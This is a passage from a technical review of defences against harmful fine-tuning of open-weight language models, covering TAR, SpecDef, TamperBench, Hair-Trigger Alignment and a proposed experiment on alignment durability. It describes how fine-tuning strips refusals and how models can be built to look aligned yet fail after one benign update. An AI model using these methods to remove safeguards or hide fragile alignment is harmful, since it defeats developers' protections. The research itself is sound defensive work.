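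Ordinary alignment training would reach the same weights after roughly 800,000 steps, so the simulation's only advantage in this tiny model is that it gets there much faster. In a large network, it could produce weights that more alignment data never would.

### Why entropy worked better than a high loss

The obvious choice for $L_{\text{TR}}$, which Henderson and colleagues had used, is the negative of the attacker's loss. This rewards the outer loop for making harmful text hard to predict. But the loss on a text has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it by making the model increasingly confident in wrong predictions, and may become unstable. In experiments, the attacker's loss also rose sharply during the first few simulated steps but stayed low in the later ones, so the fine-tuning recovered quickly.

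Tamirisa and colleagues therefore rewarded high entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions, whatever the right answer is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The maximum entropy is the logarithm of the number of possible tokens, about 11.8 for Llama 3. A model at that maximum gives every possible token the same probability. As training with this objective went on, the copy came to be still guessing blindly at all 64 simulated steps. The aim was to keep the attacker's loss flat at a high value throughout, since a loss that only starts high can fall later.

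TAR clearly changed the loss landscape along the path tested. In a 1,000-step test, the loss never fell below 7, while a model with an earlier unlearning safeguard recovered in under 20 steps. The loss also stayed flat for longer when the researchers lengthened the simulated runs from 8 steps to 64.

### The original results and their cost

The researchers measured restricted knowledge with the WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25%. The third column gives the average score across up to 26 fine-tuning settings, most of which ran for 500 steps.

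| Restricted subject | Undefended | TAR | TAR after fine-tuning | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

Scores on restricted knowledge stayed near chance, but general knowledge scores fell by 10.6 points on average. TAR helped much less with refusals, which are closer to what alignment usually means. The attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it, and the score on a ten-point conversation test dropped from 8.1 to 6.3.

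Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training on economics texts raised economics scores by 5 points and biosecurity scores by only 2. But Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when the safeguard withstood harmful fine-tuning, the model's general knowledge was also low afterward. A legitimate user whose data happened to include some restricted material could end up with a broken model.

### Why the early claims did not hold

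Based on 28 test settings, the first version of the paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of those tests on the released biosecurity model five times each, changing only the random seed. The published results fell within the range they found. But in each test, at least one of the five runs raised the biosecurity score above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

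Tamirisa and colleagues later traced part of the discrepancy to a software fault that overrode their random seeds, so the test runs presented the data in orders already used in the model's simulated fine-tuning. With the fault corrected, protection was consistent for 500 steps but varied a good deal by 1,000. In the revised paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

Using an average as the headline figure also hid failures. Two of the 28 settings largely defeated the safeguard even in the original tests, but they hardly affected the average. An average is a poor measure of resistance to deliberate removal, since an attacker needs only one setting that works.

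Another experiment in the revised paper shows how much the protection depends on which kinds of fine-tuning the developer simulates. One kind had broken earlier versions of TAR, bringing the biosecurity score to 58.7%. After the researchers added short runs of it to the inner loop, the score was 29.7%. They reasonably present this as evidence that developers can patch vulnerabilities, but developers can only patch those found before release.

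Qi and colleagues also found that TAR damaged the model more than the original tests had shown. It reduced the model's score on school mathematics from 74.4% to 4.8% and on a programming test from 54.7% to 21.1%. The model often produced nonsense when asked basic biology questions such as what microbiology is. It also became less safe in other respects, answering 18.8% of the harmful requests in one collection, up from 4.3%.

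The defended model's gradients were enormous in the first few steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues suspect that these gradients pushed the weights off course and damaged the model, and that this explains the protection that did exist. If so, the high, flat loss afterwards may have come partly from the damage and not only from a flat landscape. Damage would also fit the drop in general knowledge that Tamirisa and colleagues saw. As with circuit breaking, fine-tuning on unrelated text also brought back much of the dangerous knowledge.

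Qi and colleagues got results similar to those for TAR when they tested representation noising, a defence whose original tests had involved no randomness. According to a 2025 review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in tests by other researchers is several hundred.

### Making harmful training destroy the model

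Some later methods let harmful fine-tuning proceed but try to make it ruin the model. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) train a model so that its gradient on harmful data, $g_a$, points against its gradient on harmless data, $g_b$. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers the harmful loss changes the harmless loss by about $-\eta\,g_a^{\top}g_b$, so the harmless loss rises when the gradients oppose each other. The training also makes harmful answers less likely, so recovering them takes more steps and does more damage. The defence lowered Llama 2's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, but the most intense harmful fine-tuning then reduced it to below 30%. The researchers count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%, and no defended model met that definition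 in their main tests. One narrowly did in a separate test on kinds of harm that the defence had not trained on, where the mildest fine-tuning produced a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. The undefended model's harmfulness score was 27.1%. The researchers leave open whether the method works on very large models or against attackers who take care to preserve general ability.

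### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

TamperBench, a broader benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. For each combination of model and tampering, an automated search tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and rates how useful the answers are to someone making harmful requests.

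Every model reached a worst-case score above 0.74. TAR's worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88, but TAR had also reduced the MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering. A model that weak probably gives poorer answers to harmful requests too, so some of the 0.12 difference may reflect lost ability rather than a surviving safeguard.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models with about 8 billion weights. On two of the models, four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level. TAR reduced it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A larger model did no better in a smaller set of trials, where the same form of tampering raised harmfulness to 0.93 in the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model and 0.83 in the 8-billion-weight one.

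One of their experiments shows that testing a defence only on the conditions it was built for can overstate how well it works. They made a much weaker version of one kind of tampering and tuned two defences specifically to resist it. One was Booster, which simulates a single harmful training step and penalises the model for learning from it. On Qwen3-8B, tuned Booster cut harmfulness after the weak tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength version, every defended model had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82, with or without the tuning.

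The benchmark also compares pretrained models with their post-trained versions, which roughly tests whether a developer's ordinary alignment training gives a model any resistance to tampering. In Qwen3, one of the two main model families, the post-trained models were generally less harmful after tampering than the pretrained ones, with average scores of 0.76 versus 0.84 at 4 billion weights. In Llama 3, the other main family, the post-trained models were more harmful, though only slightly at 3 and 8 billion weights.

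This is partly because the harmfulness score rises with the quality of an answer as well as with the model's willingness to give one. Tampered Llama models refused about equally often with and without post-training, but the post-trained ones wrote better answers. Tampered Qwen models refused more often if they had been post-trained, and they also wrote worse answers. The details of Qwen's alignment training are unknown, so the comparison can't show whether the amount of alignment data, its content or something else made the difference.

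### Longer simulations, and longer attacks

If a defence fails because it simulated too little fine-tuning, the natural remedy is to simulate more. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a method called PATCHER that does this cheaply. It runs a long simulated attack, records how far the weights moved, and reuses that displacement for many defensive updates before running another. The paper's theory concerns the error in the defender's gradient, relative to the gradient for the attack that actually happens. For small learning rates $\eta$, the error is at most about

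$$\eta\,\big(M_-\,T_{\text{test}} + M_+\,G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big),$$

where $T_{\text{train}}$ and $T_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of simulated and actual attack steps, and the other symbols are constants describing the two losses. Longer simulations shrink the second term. The first term remains even when the lengths match, and it grows with the length of the actual attack. The result also assumes that the attacker uses the same data as the simulation.

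PATCHER improved on ordinary safety training, but unevenly. In the main tests, on a model with 1.5 billion weights, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on one harmful dataset was 18.2% with PATCHER and 56.0% with ordinary safety training. On another harmful dataset, the rates were 71.4% and 76.1%. The 53% to 68% improvements quoted in the abstract all come from the most favourable of three datasets. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in every comparison, with an attack success rate of 91.2% in the first.

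A longer simulation also can't solve the problem, because the attacker decides how long to train, and does so after the developer has released the weights. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined 15 defences and found that each relies on limited assumptions about the attack. Some assume that the weights will stay within a certain region, others that the attack will resemble a short simulation or that a trained link between harmful and harmless behaviour will persist. Nothing ensures that these conditions hold once someone else is training the model.

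They tested six of the defences on four models by continuing the same harmful fine-tuning and measuring the results along the way. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. That count overstates how badly the defences failed, since the smallest increase was only 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no safeguard in public weights can withstand unlimited training. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. In the most aggressive setting on Llama 3.1, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference by then.

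The one clear exception was VAA, which trains for resistance to weight changes and concentrates on the alignment examples the model handles worst. It kept harmfulness on the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout, but it also lowered Zephyr's general score from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began, and it protected the other models much less well. Two of the six defences were meant to make harmful training self-destructive, but on Zephyr one of them let harmfulness rise from 0.028 to 0.521 while general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. The six did not include TAR or the method of Wang and colleagues.

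### Which landscape methods the failures count against

These results are strong evidence against one way of shaping the loss landscape, in which the developer predicts how later training will go and picks weights that make the predicted runs fail. The methods changed the landscape. TAR's flat stretch lasted well beyond the 64 steps it simulated, and Booster nearly neutralised the weak tampering. But the changes covered too few of the routes that training can take, and the changes that held longest often damaged the model.

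Protection from a changed loss landscape wouldn't depend on anticipating the attacker's data if the developer could slow learning in every direction, or in all the directions that refusals depend on. The failures of TAR and its successors provide little evidence about whether this is possible, but they are good reason to distrust a new method's durability figures until people other than its developers have tried to break it.

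The failures aren't evidence for using more alignment data either. None of these studies varied the amount of alignment data while holding the defence fixed, and most of the models tested had already been through their developers' full post-training.

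## Changing how weights respond to training without changing behaviour

A developer who can't predict which data an attacker will use could try to slow down all further training instead. This is possible because many settings of a model's weights give exactly the same outputs but respond very differently to a gradient step. Moving from one such setting to another is called reparameterisation.

The smallest example is a model with two weights, $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$. Only the product of the weights affects the output, so the weights (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) give identical answers to every input. Suppose the model fits one training example perfectly, with $x = 1$ and a target of 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The matrix of curvatures is then

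$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & w_1w_2\\ w_1w_2 & w_1^2\end{pmatrix},$$

and its largest curvature is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. This is 2 for the first setting and 100.01 for the second. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, because each step then overshoots the minimum by more than the distance it had to cover. The largest stable step is therefore 1 for the first setting and about 0.02 for the second.

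Now suppose someone trains both models towards a new target of 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the first model's output moves from 1 to 0.90. The second model's output jumps to −4.0, much further from the target than it started.

High curvature doesn't always slow learning, though. With a step size of 0.01, the second model reaches almost exactly 0.5 after one step, while the first only reaches 0.99. Training becomes slow when the model also has to learn in a direction of much lower curvature. If both models have a third, independent weight with a curvature of 1, and each model's step size is 1 divided by its largest curvature, the error in the third weight halves after one step in the first model and after 69 steps in the second. The speed of training therefore depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) points out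 that a high ratio is necessary but not sufficient for slow training.

Reparameterisation was first a problem for a different theory, that networks in flat minima do better on new data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) showed that it can make a flat minimum sharp, or a sharp one flat, without changing the function the network computes. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights, which makes the two settings above equally flat. This is sensible for predicting accuracy on new data, which depends only on the outputs, but it would predict tamper resistance poorly because the two settings react so differently to the same training step.

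### How SpecDef raises the curvature

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) turn this into SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), which defends models with public weights by raising the curvature. They chose this approach after considering two others. Trapping later training in a bad local minimum looked impractical because such minima are rare in deep networks and very hard to find. Moving the weights further from those an attacker wants looked no better, since a pretrained model already starts close to good settings for most tasks.

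The theory behind this choice gives the number of gradient steps that is enough to find a point where the gradient is smaller than $\epsilon$. If the curvature never exceeds $L$, and the weights start at a distance $d$ from such a point, that number is

$$k = \frac{L^2d^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Raising $L$ a hundredfold multiplies the number of steps guaranteed to be enough by 10,000. For the best general gradient method on a bowl-shaped loss, that number grows only tenfold. Rosati and colleagues say that SpecDef provably slows training, which is a bit too strong. These formulas prove that a certain number of steps is enough, not that a particular model needs that many. For example, the two-weight model with a curvature of 100.01 needed only one step.

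Rosati and colleagues raise the curvature by changing the singular values of the weight matrices. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the singular values are the factors by which that matrix stretches the input along its main directions. They derive a lower bound on a network's largest curvature that rises in proportion to the largest singular value of a matrix inside it. The bound also depends on how well the main directions of neighbouring layers line up. In a toy network with three layers, raising one singular value from 1 to 1,000 increased the largest curvature of the output from 1.5 to 580 on average.

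In most of the language-model experiments, they picked five layers at random and multiplied the 25 largest singular values of each by a factor $\alpha$, usually between 1,000 and a million. Directly after each altered layer, they inserted a new one that shrinks the same directions by the same factor:

$$W = \big(U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^{\top}\big)\big(U\tilde\Sigma V^{\top}\big).$$

Here $W$ is the original matrix, $U$ and $V$ contain its main directions, $\Sigma$ contains its singular values and $\tilde\Sigma$ contains the raised ones. The right-hand bracket is the altered layer and the left-hand bracket is the inserted layer. Their product is $U\Sigma V^{\top} = W$, so the outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors. The extra layer is necessary because standard networks apply a nonlinear function between layers. Multiplying the input of such a function by ten usually doesn't multiply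 its output by ten, so shrinking the next existing layer wouldn't cancel the change.

Even with $\alpha$ at a billion, scores on four general tests changed by at most one point. Altering ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took under 15 seconds.

SpecDef is the clearest case of an architectural change to the loss landscape. It adds layers without using alignment data or changing the model's answers, so any difference in how later training goes must come from the landscape. Most other comparisons of data and optimisation also changed the model's behaviour.

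It also works differently from earlier defences. Rosati and colleagues examined the weights of several defended models, including one trained with TAR, and found singular values close to those of the ordinary model. They suspect that these defences flatten the loss on particular harmful data, which leaves later training with very small gradients. They also found this flatness easy to undo.

### Steps needed to relearn hazardous biology

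The main test measured how quickly a model could relearn hazardous biology. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,020 WMDP biology questions, six per step, and tested it on another 255. They stopped each run when accuracy passed 60%, when perplexity on encyclopedia text doubled, or after 510 steps. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and they treated a doubling as divergence, a sign that training had broken the model.

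They compared SpecDef with other published defences, including TAR and the model that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on filtered data. The last three columns give the average number of steps needed to reach 60% at three learning rates.

| Model | Starting accuracy | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| Unlearning only | 20.4% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
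| Representation noising | 32.5% | not reached | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not reached | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 40.8% | no result | not reached | 126 |
| Unlearning and SpecDef ($\alpha$ = 10,000) | 20.4% | diverged | diverged | diverged |

At the highest learning rate, the ordinary model took 10 steps, TAR 66 and the filtered model 126. All the SpecDef runs diverged by the tenth step, with accuracy still around 20%. At the lowest rate, TAR and representation noising also looked secure, so testing only at that rate would have been misleading.

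The rows are not fully comparable. The filtered model isn't a version of Llama and had far less training data. The table also has no row for the unfiltered version of that model, so some of the 126 steps may be due to the filtered model being a weaker learner. The other models are based on two different releases of Llama 3.

Rosati and colleagues count divergence as a success for the defence. This is reasonable, but it means the last row measures something different from the others. TAR and filtering slowed learning, whereas SpecDef made training diverge. Each run also stopped once perplexity had doubled, so the results don't show whether the model would have recovered with more training.

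The 60% target is also a problem, because the ordinary model started 12 points below it and reached it after training on only 60 questions. Those questions can hardly have taught it much biology, so the models may partly have been learning to pick the longest answer, which often works on this test.

A less important possible confound is that the SpecDef model had already been through unlearning. This explains its low starting score, but it was not what made training diverge, because Rosati and colleagues got much the same result when they applied SpecDef to an ordinary model.

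### Weak settings, side effects and the limit theorem

SpecDef protected refusals less reliably than it blocked the relearning of biology. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary model on harmful answers at the lowest learning rate, it took 293 steps for more than 60% of its answers to become harmful. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, the runs ended after 13 steps on average, and not all of them diverged. At least one model therefore lost its refusals in less than a tenth of the steps the ordinary model took. All the runs diverged only when $\alpha$ was a million, and the share of harmful answers then stayed below 5%.

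The two-weight model shows why this can happen. Higher curvature gives a step of the same size a larger effect, which speeds up learning until the steps become unstable. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and intend SpecDef only for multipliers large enough to make training diverge. But that threshold varies with the task and the learning rate. They tested an image model from which other researchers had removed Van Gogh's style. SpecDef prevented the model from relearning the style at three of five learning rates when $\alpha$ was 10,000, and at all five when $\alpha$ was a million. A developer would have to find the threshold by testing, and a value slightly too low could leave the model easier to tamper with than before.

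Unlike TAR, SpecDef also blocks harmless training. A company couldn't adapt a SpecDef model to its own documents without first removing the protection. Quantisation breaks the model because rounded weights can't represent the enormous range of values that SpecDef creates. Users of public models rely on both fine-tuning and quantisation, so these are serious drawbacks.

They also limit what we can learn about alignment from SpecDef, because it doesn't specifically protect refusals. It ruins the whole model before training can change any one behaviour, and the broken model gives few harmful answers because few of its answers are coherent. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future versions could restrict the effect to particular kinds of data, but they haven't built one.

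Their limit theorem shows that, for a broad class of methods that slow training, including SpecDef, an informed adversary can restore fast training using resources that grow linearly with model size. They conclude that such methods can't guarantee security against a capable attacker, though they may deter people with little skill or computing power. They also suggest that these methods could help prevent accidental removal of safeguards. That use is rather narrow as long as SpecDef blocks all training, because developers who accidentally weaken a model's refusals do so during training they wanted to do.

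Another architectural defence makes training memory-intensive as well as unstable. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, replace each feed-forward block of a model with a much deeper stack of small layers that has about as many weights. They train each stack to imitate the block it replaces, so the outputs match closely but not exactly. Fine-tuning has to keep every layer's intermediate results in memory, so its memory use grows with the depth of the stack. They report that the defence withstood attackers who knew how it worked, but so far the only tests are their own.

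Filtering keeps a model from learning harmful facts in the first place, but a lack of information doesn't guarantee slow learning either, according to Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026). *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* argues that reparameterisation changes how fast a model learns without changing the amount of information in its weights. The paper constructs a model that has no information about the harmful data, by either of two measures, yet recovers in one gradient step. Filtering may still work in practice, and of the models that reached 60%, the filtered one took longest. But developers have to measure relearning speed directly, because they can't infer it from what the model lacks.

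### Identical outputs and different durability

The same mathematics can make alignment more fragile without changing a model's behaviour. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., January 2026) proved that, of two models with identical outputs, one can lose its alignment after a single training step while the other keeps it.

For example, a model might score each request and refuse when the score is positive. A request consists of two numbers, $x$, and the score is $w_2(w_1\cdot x)$, where $w_1$ is a pair of weights. If $w_1$ is (1, 1) and $w_2$ is 1, a harmful request, (0, 1), has a score of 1 and the model refuses it. Someone then trains the model on a harmless request, (1, 0.1), to lower that request's score from 1.1 to 0.1. After one step of size 0.01, the harmful request's score has barely fallen, from 1 to 0.988.

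If we now divide both numbers in $w_1$ by 100 and multiply $w_2$ by 100, every request keeps the same score, so no test of the model's answers could reveal the change. But after the same training step on the same harmless request, the harmful request's score is −9, and the model complies. The large value of $w_2$ magnifies the effect of the slight overlap between the two requests.

Bakman and colleagues do this with a matrix in place of the single factor of 100. They rewrite the last two layers of a network as

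$$W_2W_1 = (W_2A)(A^{-1}W_1),$$

where $A$ is any matrix that has an inverse. Under mild conditions, for any training data and any forbidden answer, some choice of $A$ makes the model give that answer after one step. Even unlimited testing of the original outputs therefore can't certify that alignment will last. A second theorem extends this to many forbidden answers at once. If the hidden layer has $h$ units, Bakman and colleagues show that a single update can produce up to $h-1$ of them, so larger networks can hide more.

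The paper's definition of durable alignment is extremely strict because it requires the model to stay aligned after a single training step of any size. A large enough step would break almost any real model. The proof doesn't depend on this strictness, since it fixes the step size in advance and still finds a suitable $A$. However, it only covers updates to the last two layers, with the rest of the network frozen.

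Bakman and colleagues tested whether something similar is possible in a real language model. They trained fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B to behave well at first and badly after one simulated update on 32 harmless instructions from Alpaca, which is roughly TAR in reverse. They made one version each for safety, honesty and privacy. The table compares these with the ordinary model before and after one real update on the same 32 instructions.

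| Measure | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Fragile, before | Fragile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, AdvBench | 97.5% | 97.3% | 95.4% | 8.5% |
| Safe answers, HarmfulQA | 96.6% | 96.5% | 94.7% | 42.7% |
| Correct trivia answers | 58.8% | 58.2% | 54.9% | 6.2% |
| Private facts revealed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

AdvBench and HarmfulQA are collections of harmful requests, and the private facts concern invented authors the model was supposed to have forgotten. Before the update, the fragile versions scored slightly worse than the ordinary model, but hardly enough to raise suspicion. After the update, the safety version gave safe answers to fewer than one in ten AdvBench requests.

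The effect didn't depend on those exact 32 instructions. A step on other Alpaca examples did almost as much damage, leaving only 9.4% of AdvBench answers safe, and after 200 steps on such examples the share was still only 31.7%. A step on Dolly reduced it to 22.3%, but a step on school mathematics left it at 92.3%. But mathematics isn't reliably harmless. When Bakman and colleagues trained a fragile version with steps ten times as large, one mathematics step of that size made nearly all its AdvBench answers harmful, according to another grader.

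These models don't produce exactly the same outputs as the ordinary one, so a thorough enough test might still detect them. Bakman and colleagues reply that the builder of a fragile model could add the questions from any fixed test to its training data. That is a good answer for public tests, but not for questions the builder never sees.

For the two-branch proposal, the theorem means that durability depends on the weights and not only on behaviour, so a developer could in principle change it without adding alignment data. The proof shows how to turn a durable model into a fragile one with the same outputs, but not how to make an ordinary model durable. SpecDef tries to make models durable, and it succeeds only by making the model almost untrainable.

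Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces models this fragile, and the ordinary Llama in their tests was unaffected by a single step. Milder differences do seem to arise unintentionally, as in Lu and colleagues' six copies of one model, which behaved alike until further training. To learn how durable a model's alignment is, a developer will therefore have to train copies of it further and retest them, or find a measurement of the weights that predicts the result.

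## Comparing the cases and designing a test that separates the explanations

The eight main cases don't settle whether a measurement of the weights could predict durability, because each changed something different and measured the outcome differently.

| Case | What changed | Weights (billions) | Result of further training | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Number of alignment examples; amount of pretraining | 0.5 to 13 | Did not survive opposing training; more examples, larger fall | Data |
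| Tice and colleagues | Documents about well-behaved AI | 6.9 | Survived benign, not narrowly harmful | Data |
| Sam and colleagues | When safety data began in pretraining | 1.7 | Partly survived mathematics | Data (timing) |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Removal of hazardous biology from pretraining | 6.9 | Survived benign; slower relearning from biology papers | Neither (missing knowledge) |
| Springer and colleagues | Later training data | 1.7 and 3 | Most benign and all harmful training eroded safety | Landscape |
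| Guo and colleagues | Number of alignment examples; method of later training | 7 and 8 | Did not survive ordinary benign training; gentler methods helped | Both |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | Simulated fine-tuning before release | 8 | Survived some harmful training, failed in outside tests | Landscape |
| Rosati and colleagues | Curvature, with the same outputs | 8 and 20 | Training diverged at strong settings | Landscape |

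### What each explanation predicts

If the volume of alignment data explains durability, then of two models with equal curvature, the one trained on a larger share of alignment data should keep refusing for longer. If elasticity also holds, a model whose alignment has been erased should return to its pretrained behaviour. A model whose pretraining data was 10% alignment data would already refuse some harmful requests after pretraining, so its refusal rate should stop falling before it reaches zero.

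If the landscape explanation is right, models with equal data and equal outputs will differ in durability when their curvature differs. Whether curvature helps or hurts depends on which loss is curved. In Springer and colleagues' theory, safety lasts longer if the loss on refusals is flat. Rosati and colleagues slow training by making the attacker's loss steep. They doubt that simply flattening that loss would help, because a flatter loss tolerates larger training steps. A model's loss could be flat on refusals and steep on the attacker's data, so a test has to measure both.

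The content of alignment data and its placement in training might matter more than either the amount of data or the loss landscape. If so, rewriting a fixed number of alignment tokens, or moving them to another stage of training, should change the durability of alignment more than adding many more tokens does.

### Why data and landscape need not be rivals

The remaining explanation is mediation, in which alignment data works by changing the landscape. In its broadest form this is true by definition. Let $D$ be everything the developer trains on and $O$ the developer's optimiser. Together they produce the released weights $\theta_0$. Someone else then trains the model on data $D'$ with optimiser $O'$, and it loses its refusals after $S$ steps:

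$$\theta_0 = A(D, O), \qquad S = T(\theta_0, D', O').$$

The developer's data appears only in the left-hand equation. Unless someone mixes alignment data into the later training, the developer's data can affect $S$ only through the weights, which determine the landscape around the starting point, and no experiment could show otherwise.

Mediation becomes testable when it is defined by a property that researchers can measure. Suppose ten times as much alignment data makes a model's loss on refusals ten times flatter and lets the model survive four times as many steps. Suppose a flatness-seeking optimiser flattens the loss by the same amount without extra data, but lets the model survive only twice as many steps. If the optimiser changed nothing else that matters, flattening accounts for a factor of two. The other factor of two comes from something else the data changed, perhaps the variety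 of the model's refusals, which affects the rebound force in Huang and colleagues' account.

The two-branch proposal treats extensive data and a changed loss landscape as alternatives. If robustness came entirely from flattening the landscape, they would be two ways to flatten it, and a developer could choose the cheaper one.

### Six models and a copy of each

A test could train six models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, as in Tice and colleagues' experiments. Alignment data would make up 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the tokens, spread evenly through pretraining and midtraining. As that share rises, the ratio $k$ of other data to alignment data would fall from about 1,000 to 9. At each share, one model would train normally and the other with a flatness-seeking method, such as sharpness-aware minimisation. All six would go through the same post-training.

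Because the test measures refusals, the alignment data should consist of refusals and explanations of them, like the dialogues and articles that Maini and colleagues wrote. The 10% share would require 55 billion tokens of this text. Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, and only about half of those documents showed aligned behaviour. Repeating a small set ten times would confound the effects of volume and variety, so the researchers would have to write new documents on the same range of topics.

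A 10% share of alignment data also displaces a lot of ordinary text, and a model that has learned less in general may learn harmful answers more slowly. For the models with smaller shares, neutral synthetic documents could replace the missing alignment data, so that all six train on the same amount of ordinary text.

The models should start with the same refusal rate. This is probably easy, since every model in Sam and colleagues' experiment looked safe after instruction tuning. But equal rates can hide a large difference in confidence. In the two-weight model, $z = 6$ gives a refusal rate of 99.8% and $z = 9$ gives 99.99%, which is about one failure in 500 requests compared with usually none. Guo and colleagues use a more sensitive measure, the margin between the best-scoring word that begins a refusal and the best-scoring word that begins a compliant answer:

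$$m = \max_{t \in R} s_t - \max_{t \in C} s_t.$$

Here $s_t$ is the model's score for word $t$ at the start of its answer, $R$ is the set of refusal words, and $C$ is the set of compliant words. The researchers should record this margin but not equalize it, because extra data may protect a model partly by making it more confident.

The researchers would also make a reparameterised copy of each model, with the same outputs but higher curvature. SpecDef does this by inserting layers, which changes the architecture. The researchers can avoid that by working inside an attention head, a part of the network that passes information between words. Its value and output matrices multiply each other directly, so they can scale one up and the other down.

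The scaling has to be mild. When Rosati and colleagues multiplied the largest singular values by 1,000 and trained on harmful answers at their lowest learning rate, the runs ended after 33 steps on average instead of 293, and about two thirds of the model's answers were harmful. Much larger multipliers broke the model. Researchers running the test can learn little about refusals from a broken copy, so they should try several multipliers and keep those that leave the copy able to learn an ordinary task.

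The test would mainly measure how many fine-tuning steps it takes for the refusal rate to fall to 50%, under benign, narrowly harmful and openly harmful fine-tuning. Benign fine-tuning alone could miss a real difference. In *Beyond Safe Data*, learning to write safety verdicts in pretraining made a clear difference under harmful training but not under mathematics training. The researchers should also record the refusal rate throughout fine-tuning. *TamperTest*, a testing framework for open-weight models, monitors behaviour in this way and summarises it in one number, the tamper resistance integral. The early measurements would also test the fourth-power law in Springer and colleagues' theory.

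### Results that would refute each explanation

| Result | Explanation it would refute |
|---|---|
| At equal curvature, the 10% model lasts no longer than the 0.1% model | Volume |
| At a fixed share, a much flatter loss on refusals doesn't change durability | Landscape, for that measure of curvature |
| More data increases durability by as much as before when curvature is held equal | Mediation through that curvature |
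| A hundredfold increase in data matters more than rewriting or moving it | Content and placement |

The models won't have equal curvature by default, so the researchers could adjust the radius $\rho$ in sharpness-aware minimisation until the 0.1% model is as flat on refusals as the ordinary 10% model. These two models would then differ a hundredfold in alignment data but not in measured curvature, which makes them the most informative pair. If the 10% model still lasts longer, the extra data has an effect that this curvature measure doesn't capture. If they last equally long, and the ordinary 0.1% model fails sooner than both, the result favours mediation.

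Sharpness-aware minimisation flattens the loss on the training data. Pretraining data is mostly web text, so the loss on refusals could stay as sharp as before. A null result would count against the landscape explanation only if the researchers had confirmed the flattening on new harmful requests. To check this, they should estimate the Fisher matrix from answers sampled from the model, not from fixed refusals.

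The copies can help choose between measures of curvature. Bakman and colleagues have already proved that equal outputs don't guarantee equal durability, so it would be unsurprising if a model and its copy differed in durability. It would be more useful to learn whether a measure that predicts durability in the six originals also predicts it in the copies. A measure unaffected by reparameterisation gives a model and its copy the same score, so if their durability differs, that measure can't fully explain it.

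The documents' content and placement are the same across the six models, so testing that explanation requires two more models at the 1% share. One would get the same documents at the end of midtraining, and the other would get different documents of the same total length, such as descriptions of honest AI systems.

Another test of elasticity is whether benign fine-tuning lowers refusals as far in the 10% model as in the 0.1% model. If it does, the models aren't returning to what they learned in pretraining.

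### Studies that already cover part of the design

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, September 2026) varied the volume of data while keeping its placement fixed, using a model with 120 billion weights rather than 6.9 billion. Kyle O'Brien, who led the biology filtering, also led this experiment. The team trained the model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a special mode, marked by an invented token. They then trained it to give risky advice in that mode and tested it without the token.

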